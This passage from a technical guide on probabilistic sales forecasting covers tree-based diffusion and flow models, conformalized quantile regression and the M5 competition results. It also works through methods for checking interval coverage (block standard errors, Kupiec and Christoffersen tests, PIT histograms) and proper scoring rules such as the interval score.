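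3. To forecast, start from a purely random number. Remove a little of the estimated noise, add a smaller amount of new noise, and repeat, typically for 50 steps. The result is one simulated outcome.
4. Repeat step 3 many times and take quantiles of the results.

The simulated outcomes can follow a skewed distribution or one with two peaks. Training is fast (53 seconds on a laptop for 112,000 rows), but generating each simulated outcome takes its own series of steps. The theory covers only continuous outcomes, so the method is poorly suited to small counts.

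In *Conditioning Tree-Based Diffusions and Flows for Probabilistic Tabular Regression*, Koemen (2026) attributes some of Treeffuser's weaknesses to settings borrowed from neural networks. Boosted-tree software sorts each input, including the noisy outcomes, into a fixed number of bins. Strong noise spreads these outcomes over a range many times wider than the data, so the same bins are too coarse to capture the small differences that matter when noise is weak. Koemen's diffusion version lets the user rescale the noisy outcomes, choose which noise levels get the most training, and apply diffusion to the errors of a point forecast instead of the outcomes themselves.

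A second version uses flow matching. The trees learn a velocity, which is the speed and direction for moving a noisy value towards a plausible outcome. Only the starting value is random, and five steps are enough.

Koemen tested both versions on eleven standard regression datasets. The skill score in the table is the proportional improvement in the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) over always issuing the historical distribution. The CRPS is the pinball loss averaged over all quantile levels, up to a constant factor. The times cover training and simulating 200 outcomes per case, and exclude the largest dataset.

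| Method | CRPS skill | Coverage error of 90% intervals (points) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koemen's diffusion version | 0.725 | 4.9 | 323 |
| Koemen's flow version | 0.707 | 2.9 | 61 |
| Treeffuser | 0.699 | 4.7 | 196 |
| Quantile regression with LightGBM | 0.694 | 4.5 | 70 |
| CatBoost, mean and variance | 0.666 | 8.0 | 2 |
| NGBoost | 0.626 | 11.1 | 8 |

Koemen's diffusion version beat Treeffuser on all eleven datasets. Its lead over quantile regression is less certain, because the pairwise test found no significant difference between the two and the diffusion models had 40 tuning trials, while the outside methods had 25. None of the datasets is a time series, and the evaluation didn't hold out later periods, so the results don't show how well these models perform under drift.

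Bruninx and colleagues trained on hourly output from nine wind farms from 2021 to 2023, then tested day-ahead forecasts on 2024 data. The errors below are CRPS as a percentage of each farm's capacity, averaged over the farms.

| Method | CRPS in training | CRPS in 2024 | Time per forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treeffuser, tuned | 4.4% | 5.6% | 0.3 seconds |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 4.8% | 5.7% | 61 microseconds |
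| NGBoost, normal distribution | 5.0% | 6.0% | 9.5 microseconds |
| Treeffuser, default settings | 1.8% | 6.0% | not reported |

With default settings, Treeffuser clearly overfitted, and its error more than tripled on new data. Forecasters should evidently tune it, although Beltran-Velez and colleagues had suggested that users need not. The tuned version is only very slightly better than quantile regression and takes almost 5,000 times as much computation per forecast. Forecasting twelve months for 10,000 magazines takes ten hours instead of seven seconds.

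The wind models used weather forecasts as inputs and no past power output, so they were closer to ordinary regression than to models trained on lagged sales. Besher and colleagues compared methods directly on forecasting problems and found that no single approach to uncertainty was best in every case. For most reduction-based learners, boosted quantile regression seems a sensible default, and diffusion is worth trying when the distribution has an awkward shape and you need only a few forecasts.

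### Conformalized quantile regression

Quantile models have no coverage guarantee. Conformalized quantile regression (CQR), which Yaniv Romano, Evan Patterson and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2019, adds one by measuring how far outcomes fall outside the fitted interval.

1. Train a lower and an upper quantile model on one part of the data.
2. For each row in a separate calibration set, calculate a score: the lower limit minus the outcome or the outcome minus the upper limit, whichever is larger. The score is positive if the outcome lies outside the interval and negative if it lies inside.
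3. Take the *k*-th smallest score, where *k* is (1 − α)(*n* + 1) rounded up, as in split conformal prediction.
4. Subtract this score from the lower limit of each new interval and add it to the upper limit.

Suppose the planner wants 80% intervals and has nine calibration months.

| Month | Fitted interval | Sales | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 460 to 540 | 500 | −40 |
| May | 450 to 530 | 536 | 6 |
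| June | 470 to 560 | 478 | −8 |
| July | 455 to 535 | 520 | −15 |
| August | 480 to 570 | 468 | 12 |
| September | 465 to 545 | 540 | −5 |
| October | 475 to 555 | 510 | −35 |
| November | 460 to 550 | 553 | 3 |
| December | 560 to 760 | 785 | 25 |

Only five of the nine outcomes fall inside their fitted intervals. *k* is 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the eighth smallest score is 12, so the planner widens every interval by 12 copies on each side. A fitted interval of 470 to 550 for an ordinary month becomes 458 to 562, and one of 580 to 780 for next December becomes 568 to 792. If the fitted intervals had been too wide, the eighth score would have been negative and the planner would have narrowed them.

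If the scores are exchangeable, coverage is at least 80%, by the same ranking argument as for absolute errors. The advantage is that December's interval stays more than twice as wide as an ordinary month's. A single set of absolute errors from a point forecast would give every month an interval of the same width.

The guarantee is still marginal. Every interval gets the same 12-copy correction, and last December's sales would have fallen outside even the widened interval. If the quantile models perform poorly in one kind of month, the correction mostly reflects the other months. As with backtest errors, each horizon needs its own correction.

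*Valid prediction intervals for regression problems* (Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman, 2021) compares several families of interval methods on ordinary regression data and shows how a conformal step can correct poorly calibrated ones. Performance varied widely across datasets. There is less evidence from the newer tree models. Bruninx and colleagues did not report quantile regression without the conformal correction, and Koemen left calibrating the models on the same held-out data to future work, so neither paper measures what the conformal step adds.

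In time series, the scores may not be exchangeable, for the same reasons that ordinary forecast errors may not be. Sousa and colleagues therefore combine CQR with an ensemble like EnbPI's and adjust the level as outcomes arrive. They report that their method's coverage is closer to the target than EnbPI's after shifts in the data, and that its intervals are shorter.

### The M5 uncertainty competition

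The largest public test of quantile forecasts for retail took place in 2020. *The M5 uncertainty competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2022) describes the task, which was to forecast nine quantiles, from 0.5% to 99.5%, of Walmart's unit sales for each of the next 28 days. There were 42,840 series, ranging from single products in single stores to the total of all sales, so each entry contained about 10.8 million numbers. The organisers scored entries by pinball loss, scaled to make series comparable and weighted by recent sales in dollars. Sousa and colleagues note that the competition drew 1,137 participants, compared with 7,092 for the parallel contest in point forecasts, although the prizes were the same.

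Lainder and Wolfinger's winning entry, described in *Forecasting with gradient boosted trees* (2022), relied heavily on boosted trees. They warn that boosted trees and neural networks are prone to overfitting and to leakage, in which information from the test period gets into training. *Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting* (2023) describes another leading entry, which combined both kinds of model. Januschowski and colleagues report that entrants who used trees obtained their distributions either from past errors or by training on the pinball loss, and that the top competitors didn't use distributional boosting.

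The winner's loss was 0.154 and the runner-up's was 0.159. De Rezende and colleagues came sixth with 0.162. Their comparison with the organisers' benchmarks implies a loss of about 0.205 for ARIMA, a standard statistical method, so the winner's loss was about 25% lower than ARIMA's.

That margin came mostly from the aggregate series. De Rezende and colleagues' loss was 49% lower than ARIMA's on Walmart's total sales but only 13% lower on single products in single stores, where their entry ranked first. Their entry was a statistical model, not a machine-learning one, and combined exponential smoothing, a negative binomial distribution and hand-made seasonal factors. A well-chosen statistical model was therefore at least as good as boosted trees on the series that matter most for restocking shelves.

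ARIMA's normal distribution is a poor match for such series, since it can give fractional or negative quantiles for sales that are often zero. Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, reran the comparison with benchmarks designed for counts. The best of these on single products simply took the quantiles of all past sales on the same weekday. Its loss was 0.310, slightly higher than ARIMA's, compared with 0.264 for de Rezende and colleagues. Kolassa concluded that the competition's result holds against these benchmarks too.

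Januschowski and colleagues later compared other methods on the single-product series, using a different average of the pinball losses.

| Method | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Competition winner | 0.336 |
| DeepAR, negative binomial distribution | 0.347 |
| MQCNN, a neural network that outputs quantiles | 0.351 |
| Level Set Forecaster on the best point forecasts | 0.356 |
| DeepAR, default Student's *t* distribution | 0.440 |

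DeepAR is a neural network that outputs the parameters of a distribution. Replacing its default distribution with one for counts reduced its loss by 21%, leaving the winner of the probabilistic contest only 3% ahead. The Level Set Forecaster, which adds quantiles to the model that won the point-forecast contest, would have ranked among the top five on these series. It was weakest in the upper tail, where its loss at the 99.5% quantile was 57% higher than the probabilistic winner's, compared with 4% higher at the median.

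Kolassa doubts that small gains in pinball loss save a retailer much money. If a store needs to reorder and the product comes in packs of eight, forecasts of four and six units lead to the same order. At one European retailer, stores could order only 18% of 929 products as single units, and the most common pack held 12.

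## Checking whether the intervals cover what they claim

Whichever method produced the intervals, the planner has to check their stated level against outcomes that were not used to set the widths. An interval that extends to the 46th smallest of 50 past errors contains exactly 46 of those 50 outcomes by construction, however poorly it covers next year's outcomes.

### The checks, in order

The first check is overall coverage, the share of all intervals that contain their outcomes. It takes a minute and mostly catches large errors, such as software returning a 5% interval when the user asked for 90%.

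The second is coverage at each horizon. Suppose a planner issues 90% intervals for the next twelve months, and they contain 98% of outcomes at horizons 1 to 6 and 82% at horizons 7 to 12. Pooled coverage is 90%, but if errors are normal, the intervals are 41% too wide for the first six months and 18% too narrow for the last six. The planner therefore holds too much stock in the near term and too little later. A method that uses one width for every horizon tends to produce this pattern.

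The planner should also count misses above and below the interval separately, because bias can shift most misses to one side without changing total coverage. If 9% of outcomes fall above a 90% interval instead of the intended 5%, a planner who stocks up to the upper limit will sell out almost twice as often as planned.

The fourth check is coverage within each series or group, such as small and large magazines, or December and other months. Each group should be chosen because there is a reason to expect poor coverage there, since a search through enough groups will always find one with poor coverage. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) provides a software package, covmetrics, that measures how much coverage varies with the inputs.

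Finally, the planner should calculate coverage over rolling windows, such as the most recent 100 intervals, to see whether it changes over time. *Conformal Kelly* (2026) describes an experiment that used conformal intervals to decide how much to invest in eight exchange-traded funds. Average coverage was close to nominal, but coverage was 16 percentage points too low in 2022 and too high later. All of the strategy's losses came in 2022. The narrow intervals may not have caused the losses, since the same market conditions could have produced both, but an investor who looked only at average coverage would have had no warning.

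Wang and Girolimetto's electricity price intervals show a milder version of the same thing. In New South Wales, all five of their methods covered between 88.6% and 91.1% of prices at every horizon over about 2,400 intervals, but coverage over windows of 100 intervals, or 25 hours, varied appreciably. Some of that variation would occur even with perfect intervals.

### How much coverage varies by chance

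If *m* outcomes are independent and each has probability *p* of falling inside its interval, the standard error of the measured coverage is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*m*). For 90% intervals, this gives:

| Independent outcomes | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 12 | 8.7 |
| 60 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 3.0 |
| 900 | 1.0 |

With 100 outcomes, measured coverage between 84% and 96% is consistent with a correct 90% interval. Reducing the standard error to one percentage point takes about 900 outcomes, which is 75 years of monthly data from a single series.

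Each split of the data leaves fewer outcomes per group and adds another chance of a false alarm. If 90% intervals are correct, their measured coverage over 100 independent outcomes has about a 3% chance of falling outside the range 84% to 96%. With 20 such groups, the chance that at least one falls outside is 44%. The same applies to rolling windows. A run of 2,400 intervals contains 24 separate windows of 100, and the chance that at least one falls outside the range is about 50%.

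### The luck of the calibration set

The standard error above assumes that the interval's true coverage is fixed at 90%, but with split conformal prediction, true coverage depends on which past errors the planner happened to have.

Suppose 50 past errors and all future errors are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Let *F*(*e*) be the probability that an absolute error is no larger than *e*. The interval extends to the 46th smallest past absolute error, so its true coverage is *F* evaluated at that error. Applying *F* to all 50 absolute errors keeps them in the same order and turns them into independent, uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. The true coverage is therefore the 46th smallest of these 50 numbers.

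For that number to equal *c*, 45 of the others must lie below *c*, each with probability *c*, and 4 must lie above it, each with probability 1 − *c*. The probability density of the true coverage is therefore proportional to

*c*⁴⁵(1 − *c*)⁴,

which is a Beta distribution with parameters 46 and 5. A Beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b* has mean *a*/(*a* + *b*) and variance *ab*/[(*a* + *b*)²(*a* + *b* + 1)]. Here the mean is 46/51, or 90.2%, and the variance is 230/(51² × 52), or 0.0017. The standard deviation is 4.1 percentage points.

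The conformal guarantee applies only to the mean of this distribution. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) uses the lower tail to define a "bad calibration" event, in which true coverage is well below the nominal level. With 50 errors, there is an 11% chance that true coverage is below 85%.

For other sample sizes, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance of the true coverage as α(1 − α)/(*n* + 2), apart from rounding. For a 90% interval and 500 errors, the standard deviation is 1.3 points. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, calculated how many errors a planner needs for the true coverage of a 90% interval to be close to 90% with 95% probability. The planner needs 128 errors for it to be within 5 points and 3,448 for it to be within 1 point.

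Testing on a limited number of outcomes adds further variation to the measured coverage. Marques shows that the number of outcomes inside their intervals then follows a beta-binomial distribution, a binomial distribution whose success probability is drawn from a Beta distribution. With 50 calibration errors and 100 test outcomes, the measured coverage has a standard deviation of 5.1 percentage points.

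The right standard error depends on the question. Suppose measured coverage is 84%. If the planner wants to know whether this particular interval width is right for the future, the standard error is 3 points, and the result is two standard errors too low. If the planner wants to know whether the procedure works, the standard error is 5.1 points, and 84% could easily be bad luck with the calibration set. A programmer can also use the beta-binomial distribution to test new software. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends comparing average coverage over many random splits with its theoretical value, because a mismatch probably means a bug. This test works for shuffled data but not for a time series in its original order.

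### Overlapping forecasts

Overlap affects the test outcomes as well as the backtest errors, because misses of overlapping forecasts come in runs. If hits *k* months apart have correlation *ρ*ₖ, the variance of measured coverage is approximately the independent variance multiplied by

1 + 2(*ρ*₁ + *ρ*₂ + *ρ*₃ + …).

Dividing the number of outcomes by this factor gives the effective sample size.

Suppose sales follow a random walk and each month's forecast for twelve months ahead is the latest value. Each forecast error is the sum of twelve independent monthly shocks. Errors from forecasts made one month apart share eleven of those shocks, so their correlation is 11/12. The correlation between their hits is lower, at 0.63, because two similar errors can fall on opposite sides of an interval limit. The hit correlation falls to 0.16 for forecasts made six months apart and to zero at twelve.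 With 100 forecasts, these correlations make the variance of the measured coverage about 5.7 times what it would be if hits were independent. The effective sample size is therefore about 18, and the standard error of coverage is about 7 percentage points instead of 3.

Outcomes pooled from many series are not independent either. If 100 magazines each have a forecast for the same month and their hits have a pairwise correlation of just 0.1, that month provides about as much information as nine independent outcomes.

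### A standard error for dependent data

A planner rarely knows these correlations but can estimate their effect from the calibration errors, as Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026) show in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*. They also prove a central limit theorem for the coverage of split conformal intervals on dependent data. In their set-up, the planner sets one interval width from *n* errors and keeps it for the next *m* outcomes.

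Let *q* be the width that would give exactly 90% coverage. If, by chance, only 88% of the calibration errors are below *q*, the planner's chosen width will be a little too large, and its true coverage will be about 92%. Measured coverage therefore differs from 90% by approximately the share of test errors below *q* minus the share of calibration errors below *q*. Both shares are averages of many hits and misses, so in large samples their difference is approximately normal, with standard error

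σ√(1/*n* + 1/*m*).

Here σ² is the variance of a single hit plus twice the sum of its covariances with later hits. For a 90% interval, σ² is 0.09 if errors are independent and larger if hits come in runs.

The theorem requires the series to be stationary and the forecasting model to be trained on separate data and then kept fixed. The errors must have a continuous distribution with no ties and a positive, finite density around *q*. The effect of a single shock on later hits and misses must also fade fast enough for the total effect to be finite. Many earlier results instead required "mixing", meaning that events far apart in time become nearly independent. Mixing is hard to verify and fails for some simple processes.

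To test whether coverage differs from the nominal level:

1. Mark each calibration error as a hit or a miss at the chosen width, and keep them in time order.
2. Cut the sequence into *B* blocks of equal length and calculate the share of hits in each. Zhai and colleagues use blocks of about *n*^(2/3) errors.
3. Multiply the variance of these shares by the block length. The result is the estimate of σ².
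4. Calculate the standard error from the formula above, and divide the difference between measured and nominal coverage by it.
5. Reject the nominal level at the 5% significance level if the result is beyond ±1.96. With few blocks, replace 1.96 with √(*B*/(*B* − 1)) times the 97.5% quantile of Student's *t* distribution with *B* − 1 degrees of freedom.

The correction in step 5 matters a lot. Zhai and colleagues simulated two processes with changing volatility 10,000 times each. In one, a large value raises the variance of the next (ARCH), and in the other, volatility drifts slowly on its own. A correct 5% test should reject in 5% of simulations. With 512 calibration errors and 512 test outcomes, the rejection rates were:

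| Standard error and critical value | ARCH | Drifting volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming independence | 14.4% | 30.6% |
| Blocks, normal | 10.5% | 12.9% |
| Blocks, Student's *t* | 4.8% | 6.2% |

Even with over 500,000 observations in each set, the test that assumes independence still rejected 16% and 32% of the time.

For monthly data, the corrected test is valid but has little power. Sixty calibration errors make only four blocks of 15, so the critical value is 3.7. Even if errors were independent, measured coverage over the next 60 months would have to fall to around 70% before the test rejected the claimed 90%. A planner with many magazines can do better by averaging the hits across magazines for each month and applying the block method to those monthly averages. This also accounts for months that are bad for every magazine at once.

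The theorem doesn't cover interval widths that change as outcomes arrive or models that the planner refits at every origin, so it doesn't apply to many ordinary backtests. In those cases, the block standard error is only a rough guide.

A series has long memory when its correlations fade so slowly that their sum is infinite. Zhai and colleagues study normal errors in which a shock from *j* steps ago has a weight roughly proportional to *j*^(−β), with β between 0.5 and 1. Above β = 0.75, the usual theory still works, and the typical deviation in coverage shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. Below 0.75, it shrinks in proportion to *n*^(1 − 2β), and its distribution isn't normal even in huge samples. With β = 0.6, halving the deviation takes 32 times as much data. In simulations with over a million calibration errors and as many test outcomes, the middle 95% of measured coverages still ran from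 84.3% to 94.0%.

Standard errors based on the normal distribution are unreliable in this case, so the paper uses block sampling. It repeatedly sets a width on one short block of the calibration data and measures coverage on the next. It then rescales the spread of the results to the full sample size, using an estimate of β. With β = 0.6, the resulting 5% test rejected correct intervals 13.9% of the time with 4,096 errors and 5.7% with a million. For two standard methods for dependent data, this rejection rate rose from around 30% to 44% as the sample grew.

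Zhai and colleagues applied this to hourly electricity demand in New England. They trained a calendar correction for the official day-ahead forecasts on 2023 data, set the interval width on 2024 data and tested it on 2025 data. Coverage was 91.2% over 8,760 hours. Assuming independence, 95% of measured coverages should lie between 89.1% and 90.9%, so the test rejects the claimed coverage. Block sampling widens the range to 84.4% to 93.5%, and the test no longer rejects it.

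The wider range seems much more credible because a heatwave or a bad day-ahead forecast affects many hours in a row. It is about the range that 330 independent hours a year would give, or roughly one per day. With a range this wide, a full year of hourly data could not have distinguished 86% coverage from 90%, so the result provides little evidence that the intervals are well calibrated.

### Counting misses and looking for clusters

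Bank regulators have faced the same problem since the 1990s. A bank forecasts a high quantile of its possible daily losses, and the regulator checks how often losses exceed it. Two tests from that field are now commonly used to check prediction intervals in general.

Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, gave his name to the test for the number of misses. If *x* of *n* intervals miss and each should miss with probability *p*, the test statistic is

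2[*x* log(*x*/(*np*)) + (*n* − *x*) log((*n* − *x*)/(*n*(1 − *p*)))].

A likelihood-ratio test compares how likely the number of misses is under the observed miss rate and under the nominal rate. If the nominal rate is right and misses are independent, the test statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time.

Suppose a planner has issued 60 one-month-ahead intervals at the 90% level. Nine missed, in months 11, 26 to 29, 43 to 45, and 57, compared with an expected six. The statistic is 2[9 log(9/6) + 51 log(51/54)], or 1.5, so the test does not reject. With 60 intervals, it does not reject for any number of misses from 3 to 11, which is coverage from 82% to 95%. With 100 intervals, it would fail to detect a true coverage of 82% about one time in three. The Basle Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, acknowledges a "grey area" in which backtest results are inconclusive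 on their own.

The planner should also fix the test period in advance. Ruodu Wang, writing in *ERCIM News*, points out that counting misses does not naturally suit data that arrive one at a time. A planner who repeats the test every month and stops at the first rejection will eventually reject many correct intervals.

Seven of the nine misses fall in two runs, so the misses are clearly not scattered at random. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, objected that most of the literature checked only the total number of misses and implicitly assumed that errors had constant variance. His independence test counts how many hits and how many misses were followed by a miss the next month.

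| | Next month hit | Next month missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a hit | 46 | 4 | 8% |
| After a miss | 4 | 5 | 56% |

The test compares two explanations of these 59 transitions. In the first, the miss rate is always 9/59, and the logarithm of the probability of the sequence is

50 log(50/59) + 9 log(9/59) = −25.2.

In the second, the miss rate depends on the previous month, and the logarithm is

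46 log(0.92) + 4 log(0.08) + 4 log(4/9) + 5 log(5/9) = −20.1.

The statistic is twice the difference, or 10.2. The critical value is again 3.84, so the test rejects independence. Adding the Kupiec statistic gives a joint test of coverage and independence, and the total of 11.6 exceeds the critical value of 5.99. The intervals have about the right coverage on average, but they do not widen when sales become more volatile. With only nine misses, these critical values are approximate, and simulating many sequences of 60 independent outcomes gives more accurate ones.

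The independence test detects only dependence between one period and the next. Suppose the intervals miss every December for five years and never miss otherwise. The Kupiec statistic is 0.2 and the independence statistic is 0.7, so the intervals pass both tests. *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data* (Clements and Taylor, 2003) found that Christoffersen's test is inappropriate when volatility follows a regular cycle, as it does within a trading day, and considered a regression instead.

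If the intervals are right, nothing known at the forecast origin should help to predict a miss. *Spectral backtests of forecast distributions with application to risk management* (2017) describes a well-known test of this, the dynamic quantile test, which regresses misses on earlier misses and on the forecasts. A planner can add a December indicator to the regression, and in this example it would predict every miss.

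### Why multi-step forecasts fail the independence test

At longer horizons, even correct intervals produce runs of misses. In the random-walk example, when a correct 90% interval for twelve months ahead misses, the next month's interval has a 67% chance of missing too. Given enough data, Christoffersen's test would reject these intervals almost every time. The Kupiec test also rejects correct intervals too often, because it assumes that misses are independent and so uses too small a standard error.

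Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, suggest splitting *h*-step forecasts into *h* separate series. For two-step forecasts, one series has the odd-numbered forecasts and the other has the even-numbered ones. If the forecasts are right, the outcomes within each series are independent. The planner tests each series at a significance level of 5%/*h* and rejects the forecasts if any test rejects.

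This works for the large financial datasets they had in mind. But 120 monthly forecasts for twelve months ahead split into twelve series of only ten outcomes each, and each series is tested at a significance level of 0.4%. The test cannot reject a series for too many misses unless at least five of its ten outcomes are misses.

It is usually better to keep all the forecasts and use tests that account for their overlap. To check coverage, the planner can use the block standard error, with blocks much longer than the horizon. To check for clustering, the planner can regress misses on information known at the forecast origin. For forecasts twelve months ahead, this means using misses from at least twelve months earlier, since more recent ones had not happened yet. The standard errors of this regression also need to allow for overlap.

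### The probability integral transform

All of these tests check one interval at a time. A planner with a full predictive distribution can check every level at once using the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the forecast probability of a value at or below the actual outcome. If the forecast is normal with mean 500 and standard deviation 80 and sales are 580, the PIT is 0.84. With simulated paths, the PIT is the share of simulated values at or below the outcome.

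If the forecasts are right and outcomes are continuous, 10% of outcomes fall below the 10% quantile, 20% below the 20% quantile, and so on, so PIT values are uniform between 0 and 1. Diebold and colleagues prove that PIT values from correct one-step forecasts are also independent. A central 90% interval contains the outcome exactly when the PIT value is between 0.05 and 0.95, so a histogram of PIT values shows the coverage of central intervals at every level.

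The table shows how common faults appear in a ten-bar histogram when both the forecasts and the outcomes are normally distributed. A correct forecast would have 10% of the outcomes in every bar.

| Fault | Lowest bar | Middle two bars (each, on average) | Highest bar | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 20% too small | 15.3% | 8.0% | 15.3% | U |
| Standard deviation 25% too large | 5.5% | 12.4% | 5.5% | Hump |
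| Mean too low by half a standard deviation | 3.7% | 8.9% | 21.7% | Rising slope |

A U shape means too many outcomes land in the tails, so the distributions are too narrow. A hump means they are too wide. A slope rising to the right means outcomes tend to be higher than forecast, and a falling slope means they tend to be lower.

Opposite biases in different groups can also produce a U shape. If forecasts are half a standard deviation too low for half of the magazines and too high by the same amount for the other half, the pooled histogram has 12.7% in each outer bar and 8.9% in each of the middle ones. Widening the distributions would not correct these biases, so the planner should first draw separate histograms by group and horizon.

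Small samples produce uneven histograms even when the forecasts are well calibrated. With 100 independent outcomes and ten bars, each bar should contain ten outcomes, give or take six. With 60 outcomes, five bars are probably enough. A planner who has only a few quantiles can do a coarser version of the same check by calculating the share of outcomes below each one.

Diebold and colleagues tested forecasts of daily S&P 500 returns on 4,298 days from 1979 to 1995. With a fixed normal distribution, the histogram had a hump in the middle and a peak at each end, a shape they call a "butterfly", because real returns include more very small and very large moves than a normal distribution would produce. Forecasts with changing volatility reduced the butterfly, and replacing the normal distribution with Student's *t* reduced it slightly further.

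A flat PIT histogram can hide faults in the forecasts. In a simulation with changing volatility, issuing the same historical distribution every day produced an almost perfectly flat histogram. The fault appeared only in the squared distances of the PIT values from their average, which were strongly correlated from one day to the next because the forecasts ignored calm and turbulent spells. Correlation in the PIT values themselves would suggest that the forecasts adapt too slowly to changes in level. For *h*-step forecasts, correlation between values up to *h* − 1 steps apart is normal.

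The planner can reduce the histogram to a single number by sorting the *N* PIT values, subtracting *i*/*N* from the *i*-th smallest, and averaging the absolute differences. *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasters with sktime and tsbootstrap* (Heidrich, Gilda and Kiraly, 2024) uses this average to measure calibration. With 100 independent outcomes, chance alone gives an average of about 0.03, so differences between methods smaller than that mean little. In the paper's small benchmark on daily US births, the method with the best score for the whole distribution ranked among the worst on this measure. A planner therefore can't use it alone to choose between methods.

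### Counts and repeated values

Suppose a small shop sells an average of half a copy of a magazine per day, and the forecast is a Poisson distribution with that mean. This is a standard distribution for counts, and here it gives these probabilities:

| Copies sold | Probability | Probability of this many or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.7% | 60.7% |
| 1 | 30.3% | 91.0% |
| 2 | 7.6% | 98.6% |
| 3 or more | 1.4% | 100% |

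Even if this forecast is exactly right, the ordinary PIT is never below 0.607. The histogram therefore has six empty bins on the left and a tall bar next to them, which looks like a serious fault in the forecast.

The randomised PIT solves this problem by spreading each outcome over the range of probabilities that belongs to it. If *F*(*y*) is the probability of *y* copies or fewer and *V* is a random number between 0 and 1, the randomised PIT is

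*F*(*y* − 1) + *V*[*F*(*y*) − *F*(*y* − 1)].

A day with no sales gets a random value between 0 and 0.607, and a day with one sale gets one between 0.607 and 0.910. If *V* is 0.4 on a day with one sale, the value is 0.728. When the forecast is right, 60.7% of days are spread evenly over the first 60.7% of the range from 0 to 1, and the days with each other count are spread over their own share in the same way, so the histogram is flat on average. Different random draws give slightly different histograms, which the planner can avoid by dividing each outcome among the bars in proportion to how much of its range lies in each.

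Zeros also distort ordinary coverage. The 5% quantile of this forecast is 0 and the 95% quantile is 2, so the "90%" interval runs from 0 to 2 and contains 98.6% of outcomes. No interval with whole-number limits covers exactly 90%. The planner should therefore compare measured coverage with the intervals' average forecast probability, here 98.6%, rather than the nominal 90%. The shares of outcomes below and above the intervals should likewise be compared with their average forecast probabilities rather than the nominal 5%, since no outcome can fall below an interval that starts at zero.

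Software must also count an outcome equal to either limit as inside the interval. If it counts only outcomes strictly between 0 and 2, measured coverage falls from 98.6% to 30.3%, even though the forecast is perfect.

Problems also arise when a continuous distribution describes data with many zeros. A normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.7 gives every day without sales a PIT of 0.24, so about 61% of the days fall in a single histogram bar. Randomisation does not help because the forecast gives no probability to exactly zero. The spike shows a real fault in the forecast, which can be fixed by using a distribution for counts or one with a separate probability of no sales.

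Repeated values can also make conformal intervals cover more than they claim. If a shop sells nothing on 95% of days and the point forecast is always zero, at least 90% of the past errors will usually be zero. The 90% interval then has zero width and a true coverage of 95%. The Beta distribution and the theorem of Zhai and colleagues both assume no ties, so neither gives the right standard error for such a series.

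## Scoring and comparing probabilistic forecasts

Coverage can be used to identify a bad forecaster but not to rank forecasters. A forecaster who issues an infinitely wide interval nine times in ten and an empty one otherwise has 90% coverage, even though those intervals are useless to a planner.

Picking the narrowest intervals among those with correct coverage doesn't work either. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) simulated a process in which, if the current value is *x*, the next value is normal with mean *x*/2 and standard deviation |1 + *x*/2|. They compared three kinds of 95% interval over 100,000 steps.

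| Interval | Coverage | Average width | Interval score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantiles of the true next-step distribution | 95.0% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| Quantiles of the historical distribution | 95.1% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Smallest average width for 95% coverage | 95.0% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The width-minimising intervals reduce coverage in volatile periods, when covering more outcomes would add the most width. They cover only 73% of outcomes when the standard deviation is 4 and shrink to a single point when it is 7.36 or more, so a planner would be least protected in the most uncertain months. Extra coverage in calm periods, when it adds little width, offsets this shortfall in the average.

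### Proper scores

A score is a number calculated from a forecast and its outcome. Lower is better here, although Gneiting and Raftery use the opposite sign. Let *S*(*P*, *Q*) be the expected score of a forecaster who issues the distribution *P* when outcomes follow *Q*. The score is proper if

*S*(*Q*, *Q*) ≤ *S*(*P*, *Q*) for all *P* and *Q*,

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when *P* = *Q*. A forecaster who believes *Q* can then do no better than to issue *Q*.

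The Brier score for a single event shows why this can hold. Suppose the forecaster believes that sales will be at most 500 copies with probability *q*, but states *p*. The score is (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't, so its expected value is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when *p* = *q*.

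Some sensible-looking scores are improper. If a score adds the interval's width to a fixed penalty for each miss, the forecaster should issue an empty interval in very uncertain months and accept the penalty. Another improper score rewards a high forecast density at the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery tested it on 16,015 forecasts of air pressure, each a normal distribution centred on the average of five weather-model runs. The standard deviation was the spread of the runs times an inflation factor. The runs were too close together, so the factor should have been above 1. The best factor was between 1.62 and 2.41 under four proper scores, but 0.05 under the density score, which amounts to claiming near-certainty.

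### The interval score

For a central interval from *l* to *u* with nominal level 1 − α, the interval score is

(*u* − *l*) + (2/α)(*l* − *y*) if *y* < *l*,

(*u* − *l*) if *l* ≤ *y* ≤ *u*,

(*u* − *l*) + (2/α)(*y* − *u*) if *y* > *u*.

For a 90% interval, 2/α is 20. If the interval runs from 80 to 120 and the outcome is 125, the score is 40 + 20 × 5 = 140. An interval from 70 to 130 contains the outcome and scores 60. If the outcome is 110, both intervals contain it, and the narrower one has the better (lower) score, 40 compared with 60.

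Which interval scores better on average depends on the true distribution. If outcomes are normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 12.2, the narrower interval is the correct 90% interval, and its expected score is 50, against 61 for the wider one. If the standard deviation is 20, the wider interval has the lower, and therefore better, expected score, at 83 against 107.

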